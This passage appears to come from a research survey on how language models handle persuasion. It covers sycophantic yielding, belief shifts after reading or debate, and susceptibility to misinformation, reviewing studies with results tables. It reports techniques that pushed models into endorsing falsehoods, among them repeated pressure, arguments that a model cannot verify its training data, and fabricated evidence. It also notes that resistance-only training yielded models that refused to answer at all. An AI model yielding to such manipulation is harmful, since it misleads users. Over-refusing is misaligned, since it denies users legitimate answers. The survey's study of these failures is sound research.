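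*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) was an early attempt to treat both problems. It describes Persuasion-Balanced Training, a method developed with trivia questions. Two small models first answer a question independently and then discuss it. At each turn, a model writes several replies. A persuader's replies appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, and a listener's replies are either receptive or resistant. Each reply starts a new branch, so the possible conversations form a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

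The score of a reply $y$ depends on whether it gives a correct answer and on what follows from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{children}(y)} s(y')$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 or 0. For example, one model correctly says that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, and the other insists on 1998. If the first stands firm and two possible replies both accept 1931, standing firm scores 3. If it gives in, the branch ends in a wrong agreement and scores 0. The researchers paired alternative replies that gave different answers, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. They used equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting.

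If the formula is taken literally, a model can score higher by wrongly refusing a correction than by accepting it. Accepting ends the branch with a score of 1. Refusing scores 0 for that turn, but the model's partner may then give the right answer in two or three alternative replies, which can bring the total above 1. This could be one reason the trees produced more examples of resistance, which the researchers then had to thin out.

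They tested the trained models on new conversations. In half of them, the model had a correct answer and was shown a wrong one, and in the other half it had a wrong answer and was shown the correct one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
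| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Resistance training produced the worst model in the table. It did badly even at keeping right answers, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. But it did best on a separate dataset that tests only resistance to persuasion towards false answers, where it cut the 70B model's rate of adopting misinformation from 61% to 15%, compared with 23% for balanced training. A developer who looked only at that dataset would therefore have chosen resistance training.

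Balanced training also eliminated the effect of a simple "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which had reduced the 70B model's accuracy from 73% to 40%. Every model became better at keeping a right answer, but the gains in accepting corrections were less consistent. The 70B model improved by 7 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 1 point, while Mistral 7B became 6 points worse.

The method also made the 70B model a better partner. Before balanced training, when it discussed trivia with the weaker 8B model, the pair's accuracy depended heavily on which model answered first, because that model was also the first to see and respond to the other's answer. When the 70B model went first, the 8B model's answer often made it less accurate. After the training, the order made little difference.

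Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined how the trained 8B model decides when to switch answers. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision 96% of the time. How confident either speaker sounded had no significant effect. In Bayesian terms, the model had learned to rely on its prior, which is sensible for trivia it recalls unreliably. But a model that does this will reject anything that sounds implausible, including a real discovery made after its training ended. The experiment doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise a good source.

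### DuET-PD: right and wrong corrections over three turns

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) built a larger test of the same balance, called DuET-PD. If a model answered a question correctly, they spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer, and if it answered incorrectly, they argued for the right one. They tested nine models on academic questions and safety questions, such as which of several responses is harmless.

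GPT-4o answered 56% of the academic questions correctly at first and 27% after three turns of misleading argument, so it lost about half of its correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B lost 97% of its correct answers and accepted 99% of valid corrections, which means it accepted almost every argument, whether valid or misleading. GPT-4o had nearly the opposite problem on the safety questions, where it gave up only 12% of its correct answers but accepted only 26% of corrections.

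Besides six styles of argument, the researchers tested plain repetition, in which the user simply stated three turns in a row that another answer was correct. The seven open-weight models abandoned 76% of their correct answers under repetition and 74% when the user also cited evidence. For the stronger GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, repetition worked 32% of the time and evidence 41%, so these models did respond to the content of an argument. The first turn usually had the largest effect and later ones added less, which is at least appropriate for repeated testimony.

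Tan and colleagues then tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. The first was a prompt telling the model to be cautious and critical. The second trained it only to resist misleading arguments. The third, called Holistic DPO, also trained it to accept correct ones. The figures are percentages after three turns.

| Remedy | Academic: right answers lost | Academic: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers lost | Safety: corrections accepted |
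|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Resisting only | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

After Holistic DPO training, the model no longer gave up most of its right answers on safety questions, and it accepted about as many corrections as before. On academic questions, it still lost almost three quarters of its right answers, probably because it knows much more about what is safe than about university-level law or physics. When a right and a wrong correction are worded the same way, a model can tell them apart only if it knows the subject, and training on dialogues can't teach it much of that. A model without this knowledge should make its answer depend on the speaker's reliability, which this test didn't vary systematically.

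### Agreeing less by committing less

A model can also avoid agreeing with a false claim by declining to answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three models this option on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", with or without reasoning first. In different versions of the prompt, the user stated no belief, a correct belief or an incorrect one. A final version told the model not to go along with the user unless the claim was true.

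When the user was wrong and Doubao answered without reasoning, the instruction cut its incorrect answers from 21.6% to 12.3%, which is a success by the usual measure. Its correct answers also fell, from 42.1% to 37.8%, and half of all its answers were now "uncertain". DeepSeek without reasoning gave 6 percentage points fewer incorrect answers, but its correct answers did not increase. Only Qwen became more accurate, most clearly with reasoning, where correct answers rose from 56.1% to 63.3%.

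With reasoning, the models were less likely to switch from a correct answer to uncertainty when the user stated a false belief. But where they had been uncertain, they more often ended up agreeing with the user. Qwen did this on 56% of the questions it had been uncertain about.

The instruction also lowered accuracy when the user was right, in all six combinations of model and reasoning setting. For Qwen with reasoning, correct answers fell by 6.6 points, from 71.0% to 64.4%, compared with a gain of 7.2 points when the user was wrong. The instruction would improve Qwen's overall accuracy only if users were wrong at least 48% of the time. If they are wrong less often than that, as one would hope, telling the model to ignore their beliefs discards useful evidence. The break-even point would vary by subject. An instruction like this makes more sense for popular myths, where many users share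 the same error, than for questions about users' own work.

### Training on pressure and evidence together

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, came closer to separating good reasons from bad ones by using a different message for each. The pressure message combined a wrong answer with the question "Are you sure?", and the evidence message was a reference note of relevant facts. They tested four small open-weight models on four sets of questions.

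Training a model only to withstand pressure often made it respond less well to evidence. In one fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure 33 points less often after this training, but it also corrected errors from a reference note 54 points less often. When the researchers trained it on both pressure and evidence, it yielded 26 points less often and corrected slightly more errors than before training, so the trade-off is not inevitable. This joint training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It worked worst for Qwen3 8B, which already resisted pressure well and yielded more often after training on three of the four question sets.

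Ma and colleagues' evidence from inside the models resembles Shapira and colleagues' results. On one set of questions, they identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to using evidence and the 50 that contributed most to yielding. Between 32 and 45 neurons were in both groups, depending on the model. They also tried to adjust the two behaviours separately by editing the models' activations. At first, 5 of the 36 settings they tested improved the use of evidence without increasing yielding. This rose to 10 of the 36 when they took the direction associated with each behaviour and removed the part it shared with the other.

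The evidence given to the models always supported the right answer, so a model could have learned to trust anything that looks like a reference note. The models were somewhat sensitive to the source, though. All four corrected fewer errors on average when the same note began with "I think", which presented it as the user's own claim. It is reasonable to give such a claim somewhat less weight, because a user may misreport what she has read. If our user tells an assistant about a dose study, the assistant should ideally check the original.

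Atwell and colleagues use Bayes' rule itself as the training target. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome, and for the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome does or doesn't happen. If the model says 30%, 80% and 40%, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

A model that answers 70% after seeing the evidence has changed its answer too much by its own standards. The researchers trained models to give answers closer to the calculated figure even when a user had stated an opinion, which significantly reduced both sycophancy and departures from Bayes' rule. The method doesn't need an answer key, so they could use it for moral judgements and for predicting how conversations would end.

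The calculation checks only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model can pass while badly misjudging the evidence. The target also leaves out the user's opinion. This is harmless when her opinion provides almost no evidence, as with the radiation deaths. But a model that followed the target exactly would give no more weight to her saying that the reactor near her house had restarted, which she may well know.

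## How opposing arguments and long reading shift a model's answers

Suppose our user uploads a book by an anti-nuclear campaigner and asks for a summary. The campaigner makes no false claims and argues that we owe something to the people who will live with our waste. That morning the assistant leaned towards reopening the reactor, but after summarising the book it leans against. Nobody pressed it to agree, so whether anything has gone wrong depends on why its answer changed.

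### Measuring a shift

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a shift is a change in a distribution. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and new material $c$ in the context, it is the move from

$$P(y \mid x) \quad \text{to} \quad P(y \mid x, c)$$

If the assistant favours reopening the reactor in 60 of 100 runs before reading the book and in 35 of 100 afterwards, its answers have shifted by 25 percentage points.

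A simpler method is to ask once before the reading and once after, and count how often the answer changes, but this can be badly misleading. If a model gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time, two samples will differ 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$) even if it reads nothing in between. If reading lowers that 60% to 35%, the answers before and after will differ 53% of the time. A 25-point shift therefore raises the count by only 5 points, and most of the changes counted are noise.

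A model's answers may really shift because it learned something from the text, such as a consideration it had not weighed. The shift may also be leakage, meaning that it goes further than the author's reasons warrant. Or the model may just be imitating the text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) showed that language models raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the context, even a random one. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same for whole sentences. With "Paris is part of France" in the prompt, that sentence becomes a more likely answer to a question about Tokyo. Similarly, a model that has just read a long conservative book might produce conservative sentences only because it has just read many of them.

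### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of these shifts, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In the debate condition, two models with opposing views discussed a moral dilemma or a borderline safety request, such as one for a guide to giving gifts to public officials. In the persuasion condition, one model used an assigned technique to try to change the other's mind over ten rounds.

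The other two conditions involved no attempt to persuade. Models either read up to 80,000 words of a political text and summarised its spirit, or researched the text on the web. Half of the 14 texts were conservative and half were progressive. The models chose sides on 51 political questions before and after the task, including one about expanding nuclear energy.

The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of supplying facts.

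| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
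| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

In the best-known result, GPT-5 changed its answers 54.7% of the time after ten rounds of discussion. That rate may not hold for moral questions in general, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models disagreed, and a model is more likely to be able to go either way on those. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moral verdicts flip mostly in ambiguous cases, where a model also tends to contradict itself when asked again. Geng and colleagues don't report how often answers change when a model is asked again without a discussion. However, GPT-5 also moved an average of 29 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, which is probably too much to be noise alone.

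Half of the questions were safety requests, which Claude often refused. Geng and colleagues think these refusals helped it persuade the other model that a request was harmful. A model that becomes more cautious after hearing about a danger may have learned something.

Geng and colleagues describe Grok's 27.2% figure as the effect of reading texts from the opposing side, but it is an average over all 14 texts. Grok changed about 34% of its answers after the conservative texts and 20% after the progressive ones. On the 0–100 scale, the conservative texts moved Grok between 10 and 56 points from its initial positions, while the progressive texts moved it by about one point at most. The conservative texts therefore had a large, real effect, but many of the changes after the progressive texts may just be borderline answers that came out differently the second time. Models also began with mostly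 progressive answers, so they had more room to move right than left.

Random changes should also occur in the research condition, so the rate of change there is a rough upper limit on noise. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so noise is unlikely to explain much of its change after reading. Gemini changed 9.5% after research and 13.0% after reading, so noise could explain most of its change after reading.

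Longer exposure had mixed effects. During persuasion, models' stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. In a test of reading lengths from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, conservative texts generally had more effect the longer they were, but progressive texts either had an effect early or had none.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the shift came from what the books said about each topic. They gave the model the text with up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a topic masked. On a small set of conservative texts and topics, Grok changed 90% of its answers both with the full text and with 200 sentences masked. They conclude that broad framing matters more than specific information. But Grok also changed between 77% and 90% of its answers when it read only the related sentences, so those sentences alone had nearly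 the same effect as the full text. A general principle can also be a reason to change an answer. A reader persuaded by Roger Scruton's case for tradition might reasonably reconsider a policy that Scruton never mentions.

A simpler explanation is that Grok was still answering from the author's point of view. It was asked which of two statements it supported just after summarising the spirit of a conservative book. Telling it that the summary was finished and asking for its own view would help rule this out.

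### Stated beliefs and actions

An assistant's actions can matter more than its stated opinions. For example, an assistant asked to choose an electricity supplier might base its choice on a view of nuclear power that it never states. Geng and colleagues therefore gave models simulated tools and had another model infer their stances from their actions.

They conclude that changes in stated belief often carry over into action, though to different degrees. In debate, GPT-5 changed what it said more than what it did, and Claude did the reverse. Similar percentages don't show that corresponding answers and actions changed, so the evidence for a link is weaker than it looks. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and denied entry to an applicant without documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official with any political views might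 have done the same.

Gemini's actions changed by 23% to 33% after every book it read, whatever the book's politics. The figure for Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which has little to say about gun control or the minimum wage, was 28%. That looks more like random variation than persuasion. Grok is an exception, since 59% to 70% of its actions changed after four of the conservative books, compared with 10% to 23% after the progressive ones. (The study's tables don't fully agree, and Grok's figures for individual books average 32% rather than the 23% in the summary.)

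*Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuading a model about one subject changes how it works on another. The study gave small models an argument on a controversial topic, then had them write code or research something unrelated on the web. Its baseline, which used no persuasion tactic, shows how much a before-and-after comparison can exaggerate a tactic's effect. GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one 52% of the time in the baseline, compared with 63% to 69% when the other side used a persuasion tactic. Llama 3.1 8B did so 87% of the time in the baseline, more often than with any tactic.

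Web research took 56% longer after persuasion than after a neutral conversation. But runs with no added conversation also took longer than the neutral ones, and the persuaded runs resembled them by most measures, so the neutral conversation may have been the unusual condition. Models that changed their stance more readily did not reliably change their behaviour more. Telling a model what it believed, immediately before the task, had a clearer effect. Models told that they held a belief made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for models told that they rejected it.

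### Mill's case for an open mind

A model can be right to change its answer after reading an opposing argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion we reject may be right, or partly right, and that even a true opinion becomes a prejudice if nobody challenges it. A model that gave the same answer whatever it read would fail by this standard.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, took their inspiration from Mill and built a benchmark of open-mindedness. It uses 107 contested issues from a Britannica website, with about a thousand arguments written by people. The model answers a neutrally worded question with no arguments, then with arguments for one side only, with three against one, or with equal numbers on both sides. Its score on an issue is

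$$\frac{100}{9}\sum_c w_c\,|p_c - p_0| \quad \text{over sets } c \text{ where the majority answer flips}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_c$ are the shares of answers for one side before and after. The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three against one and 3 for balanced ones. If a model supports a policy 67% of the time, and only 14% of the time after reading three arguments against and one in favour, this adds $0.53 \times 2 = 1.06$ to the sum.

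Grok 3 was the most open-minded of nine models, with a score 39% above the median on the ten issues that most divided the models. Claude Opus 4 scored highest of the five models that took the full test. The scores were only between 5 and 11, partly because of the formula. To score 100, a model would have to switch sides even after reading only arguments for its own side, which Mill would not have considered open-minded.

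Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on removing historic statues were initially evenly split. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when it read only criticism. When it also read a single argument in favour, it took the negative view only 7% of the time.

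The same arguments tended to work on different models, with a correlation of 0.72 between models from the same family and 0.51 between models from different ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no correlation with the rest. Some of the correlation may have little to do with particular arguments, because each argument mostly appeared alongside others for its side, and two models that just followed the majority of arguments would also have correlated.

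Balanced arguments sometimes changed whether a model answered at all. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time when it was given no arguments. It stopped refusing once it was given some, even when each side had the same number. Seeing balanced arguments doesn't seem like a reason to stop being neutral.

Triedman and Shmatikov point out that their open-mindedness score also measures how easily someone who controls a model's sources could change its opinions. They don't say whether models should be open-minded. Mill argued for listening to all sides, and a model that agrees with whichever side it has just read isn't doing that.

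### Supplying an argument

Several studies test whether a short argument changes a model's opinion. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stances stayed the same across its prompting methods in 118 of 216 model-issue combinations. GPT-5 at first agreed that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, then reversed itself after a brief counterargument. Longer pressure seems to move models more often. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models gave the same verdict in all five turns in only 31.5% of conversations. When the simulated user took a side that the model didn't start on, the model ended on that side in 44% of conversations.

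In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) interprets models' shifts toward an argument in the prompt as sycophancy. Four models rated 62 political statements from −2 to 2, with an argument for the statement, one against it, or none. Their ratings mostly followed the argument. But the prompt presented it only as "an argument", not as the user's opinion, so agreeing with it wouldn't have flattered the user. Argument strength also affected how often models moved in the argument's direction, as we would hope if they were weighing reasons. But some ratings moved against the argument. When the argument was in the same prompt as the statement, Llama 3.2's average rating rose from −0.31 to 0.07 even with arguments against the statements.

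Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five models 30 contentious questions, with and without a few one-sentence arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10% of the questions without the arguments and 43% with them. The whole gain disappeared when the arguments came from a different question, so the shift depended on their content. But for the two smallest models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, arguments from another topic of the same type worked just as well as relevant ones when the models had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree" to a direct question.

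Practice at arguing may not make a model harder to sway. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes models that became "decisive but pliable" after learning from their own judgements of which moral arguments were better.

### Pushing in both directions

Another test is to try to sway a model without giving it reasons. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two groups of people to save. They added a cue such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, then the same cue for the other group. They also repeated the original question to measure noise. The cues moved choices by 15.0 points on average, while repeating the question moved them by 1.1. Most of the cues give almost no reason to save one group rather than the other, so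 this is good evidence that the models' choices shifted without good reason.

Some cues pushed models in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 without reasoning moved against the cue in 75% of its significant shifts on this task. When this happened, models usually recognised the cue in a follow-up but said it hadn't affected them. A model that moves against a cue is still not independent of it, because someone who knew about this tendency could steer the model by arguing for the opposite of what they wanted. Reasoning weakened the effect of users' preferences and emotional appeals, but it made models more likely to copy examples.

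Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale. When an argument supported a position one or two steps from the model's own, the model moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When the position was four or more steps away, the model moved only 7% to 24% of the way. Wang and Koch consider this an inherited human bias. It could also be reasonable, because the Bayesian standard for questions of fact has the same effect. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a probability of 20% to 71%, but raises 1% to only 9%. The comparison is loose because positions on the moral scale are not probabilities that a claim is true.

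Their test of sources is easier to interpret. They gave models a position without any argument and said it was the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. The five newer models were less easily misled by a false history, adopting a supposed previous answer of their own between 12% and 42% of the time.

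In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users defend the same position for different reasons. One might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and another because the state is overreaching. Across nearly 150,000 conversations, four open-weight models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Fine-tuning on different political texts could largely erase or reverse this gap. A person who cares more about workers than about state power would also find the first argument better, so the gap may come from the models' values rather than from careless reasoning. Either way, someone who knew a model's leanings could choose arguments to suit them.

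### Control conditions for a question of value

A model that moves is manipulable if someone can steer it without giving it better reasons. To test that, an experimenter needs to know how far the answer should have moved. For a question of value, no calculation gives that figure, but good controls can still identify movement that no reason explains:

- ask again with nothing added, to measure noise
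- supply neutral text, or arguments about something else
- name the same side without giving reasons
- vary the strength of the argument, since a bad one should do less

The table shows which studies did this.

| Study | Noise | Irrelevant text | No reasons | Argument strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Triedman and Shmatikov | yes | no | no | no |
| Kaur | yes | no | no | yes |
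| Cisneros-Velarde | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wang and Koch | yes | partly | yes | rated, not varied |
| Blandfort and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | used no arguments |

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared 22 models with people and found that a model can match people's usual judgements without matching how they respond to context. But irrelevant things also sway people, so their responses are only a rough guide to how a model should respond.

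Reversing the order of the arguments would be a stricter test. A model that reads the case against nuclear power and then the case for it should end up with about the same view as if it had read them in the opposite order. People can use this test without agreeing on which view is right. MILLSTONE randomised the order of its arguments, which averages out the effect of order instead of measuring it.

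Separating new arguments from familiar ones would also help. A model has probably read the standard arguments about nuclear waste many times in training, so seeing one again should change its answer little, unless its first answer failed to take that argument into account. An experimenter could have the model write the best case for each side, then give its first answer, and then read the campaigner's book. If the model had already written down the book's arguments and its answer still changed, the book probably influenced it through something other than those arguments.

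## False claims, misleading evidence and misleading selections of true facts

The anti-nuclear campaigner's book contained no false claims, but much of what a model reads does. Suppose someone wants our user's assistant to tell people that radiation from Fukushima killed thousands. They could state this again and again, or attach an invented study. They could also stick to the facts:

> The reactors released radioactive material in March 2011. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. By November 2025, Fukushima Prefecture had counted 2,350 disaster-related deaths.

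All three sentences are true, but a reader who doesn't know that "disaster-related" refers to indirect causes will probably blame the radiation. Someone spreading false information could also put the claim on hundreds of websites, where the assistant might find it in a search or a developer might collect it to train the next model.

An assistant that knows the dose figures can reject the bare claim. To deal with the invented study, it also has to find out where the study came from. To deal with the three true sentences, it has to notice that none of them gives a cause of death.

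### Bare claims and repeated pressure

Xu and colleagues showed early on, in *The Earth is Flat because...* (2024), that persuasive conversations could lead models to assert falsehoods such as the one in the title. The conversations used repetition and appeals to logic, credibility and emotion.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) rebuilt that experiment for six models. They took yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence and had GPT-4o write up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message they asked the question again separately, because a model can reject an argument in words and still change its answer. The table shows robustness, roughly the percentage of answers that did not change from right to wrong after four messages.

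| Model | General knowledge | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 |

Every model was easier to mislead about medical research, where it probably knew less. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes the same pattern when a document contradicts a model's training. Models keep their answers about famous facts but accept the document's claims about obscure ones. Larger models did not always do better, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen outperformed one ten times larger on medicine. GPT-4o mini may have led partly because GPT-4o, the larger version, chose the questions.

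Asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner. Training on examples of successful persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's robustness to 98.6% and Mistral's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but left the Llama models below 14%. These scores don't show whether the trained models still accept valid corrections, and training only for resistance can make models less likely to accept them.

Newer models resist false claims made without evidence for longer. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. They offered no evidence, only appeals to friendship and trust, and general arguments that a language model can't really know anything. All eight models from October 2025 gave in to the appeals. Some of the eight successors tested in February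 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the appeals and explained what was wrong with them.

Even so, the researchers eventually found a way to make every model give in. They counted a model as failing if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of five runs, so the study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often.

The more resistant models failed in two steps. They conceded that they couldn't independently verify their training data, then accepted that this left them unable to be sure about the particular claim. But a model would be equally unable to verify its training data whether or not people had landed on the Moon, so in Bayesian terms the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. The models could have answered, "I can't answer your argument, but people did land on the Moon," but none did. They still had the correct information, but they treated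 a general argument about knowledge as evidence about the Moon.

In a supplement to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues report a more favourable result for GPT-5.2, which resisted all five falsehoods through 65 turns. When they gave it a "friendly" personality and pressed it at length about the Moon landing, however, it ended at 50%. They conclude that its usual firmness comes from training to maintain its position, not from a stable view of the world.

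I think that is too much to conclude from one topic. The revised study found a way to make every model give in without assigning it a personality, so the long philosophical argument may have mattered more than the friendliness. Still, companies often give their assistants a friendly personality, and it would be easy to run the same conversations with and without that personality.

A model should be harder to move when a claim is obviously false than when it is merely exaggerated. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested this with 12 health claims. Four models rated each claim on a seven-point scale and then read a statement contradicting their position. The researchers attributed it to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user ($a = 1$) to the World Health Organization ($a = 4$), and backed it with one of four kinds of evidence, from a small pilot study ($e = 1$)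 to a large randomised trial ($e = 4$). They scored the model's response as

$$\text{trust elasticity} = \frac{\text{points moved towards the new statement}}{a \times e}$$

On clearly false claims, the average was 0.02 for Qwen3.5 9B, 0.11 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Grok 3 and 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. The division makes the shifts look smaller than they are, though Qi and Lerman call all four averages near zero. A model that moved one point in all 16 combinations of source and evidence would average 0.27. Llama's score is equivalent to moving about one point out of seven each time, and Qwen's to about a tenth of a point. Even Llama and Grok, which moved the most, did not reverse their positions.

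Claims with some truth in them moved the models further. Llama averaged 0.73, equivalent to 2.7 points, on reasonable claims worded too absolutely. Some of that movement may be an improvement, since someone who agrees that a treatment "always" works should agree less when shown an exception. A model's main protection against bare falsehoods is therefore knowing the subject well, and this protection is weakest on obscure subjects and half-truths.

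### Recognising a false text and resisting it

Misleading evidence poses a different problem from false claims alone, because a model ought to respond to good evidence. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents MisBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise a misleading text when they are looking for one. It contains 431,113 questions, each with 18 misleading texts. About 7.8 million of its 10.3 million texts are therefore misleading, and the rest are correct.

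The misleading texts contain three kinds of error: wrong facts, false facts set at a different date, and confusion of the subject with something else of the same name. Each kind appears in six styles, including news reports, blogs and encyclopedia entries. The models were shown one misleading text at a time and asked whether it was misinformation.

GPT-4o flagged 91% of the texts with factual errors when it could already answer a simple question correctly, and 88% when it couldn't. Qwen2.5 72B flagged 57% and 44%, respectively. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that models can spot misinformation from inconsistencies in the text, even without knowledge of the subject.

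Another explanation is that some models tend to flag any text, misleading or not. Every text in this test was misleading, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Among the questions they could answer, Qwen2.5 3B flagged 73% of the factual errors, compared with 14% for the 7B version. A difference that large between models from the same family looks more like a general tendency to say yes or no than a difference in skill. A fair test of detection would also include the correct texts.

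Formal, objective writing was more dangerous than subjective storytelling on simple questions, but less dangerous on questions that took several steps to answer. Models detected misinformation better when they could compare the text with a description of its subject built from an outside source. This improved the success rate by 6.0% for Qwen2.5 14B and 20.6% for Gemma2 9B.

A model that recognises a falsehood when asked about it may not resist it in the middle of a task. *MisinfoBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both abilities. Its seven tasks begin with questions that have a false premise, such as how elephants use electricity to stun their prey. Later tasks put a false answer in the conversation history, or tell the model to answer from invented material. The table gives percentage scores for five of the tasks.

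| Task | Average of 16 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a false premise | 77.1 | 100 | 94.7 |
| Spot one after a misleading conversation | 40.2 | 95.1 | 85.2 |
| Answer a fair question correctly after a misleading conversation | 40.0 | 95.6 | 84.7 |
| Refuse an absurd question when told to use invented material | 19.4 | 23.7 | 60.0 |
| Answer a fair question truthfully when told to use invented material | 9.1 | 10.5 | 31.6 |

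GPT-4o spotted every false premise, and a misleading conversation hardly affected it. Llama 3.1 70B spotted 96% of false premises on their own but only 38% after a misleading conversation. When GPT-4o was told to answer a fair question from invented material, it answered truthfully only about a tenth of the time, and lack of knowledge can't explain most of that drop.

The last two tasks partly test whether a model follows instructions. Someone who writes "answer from this text" may only want to know what the text claims. If our user pasted in an article saying that radiation killed thousands and asked for the death toll it gives, the assistant should give the figure as the article's claim and add that the evidence contradicts it. That reply follows the instruction without endorsing the falsehood. A model that simply repeats the figure has failed to separate the claims it reports from the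 claims it endorses, even though it might answer correctly without the article.

### Evidence that looks real

The invented material in MisinfoBench is often easy to see through. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MISBELIEF, a benchmark with evidence designed to be hard to refute. It contains 4,800 false claims based on real news articles in eight subjects, such as health and sport. A third are plainly false, a third mix true and false details, and a third are subtle distortions. Other models wrote supporting evidence for the claims and revised it until it looked credible.

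The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings for the subtle distortions.

| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Revised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
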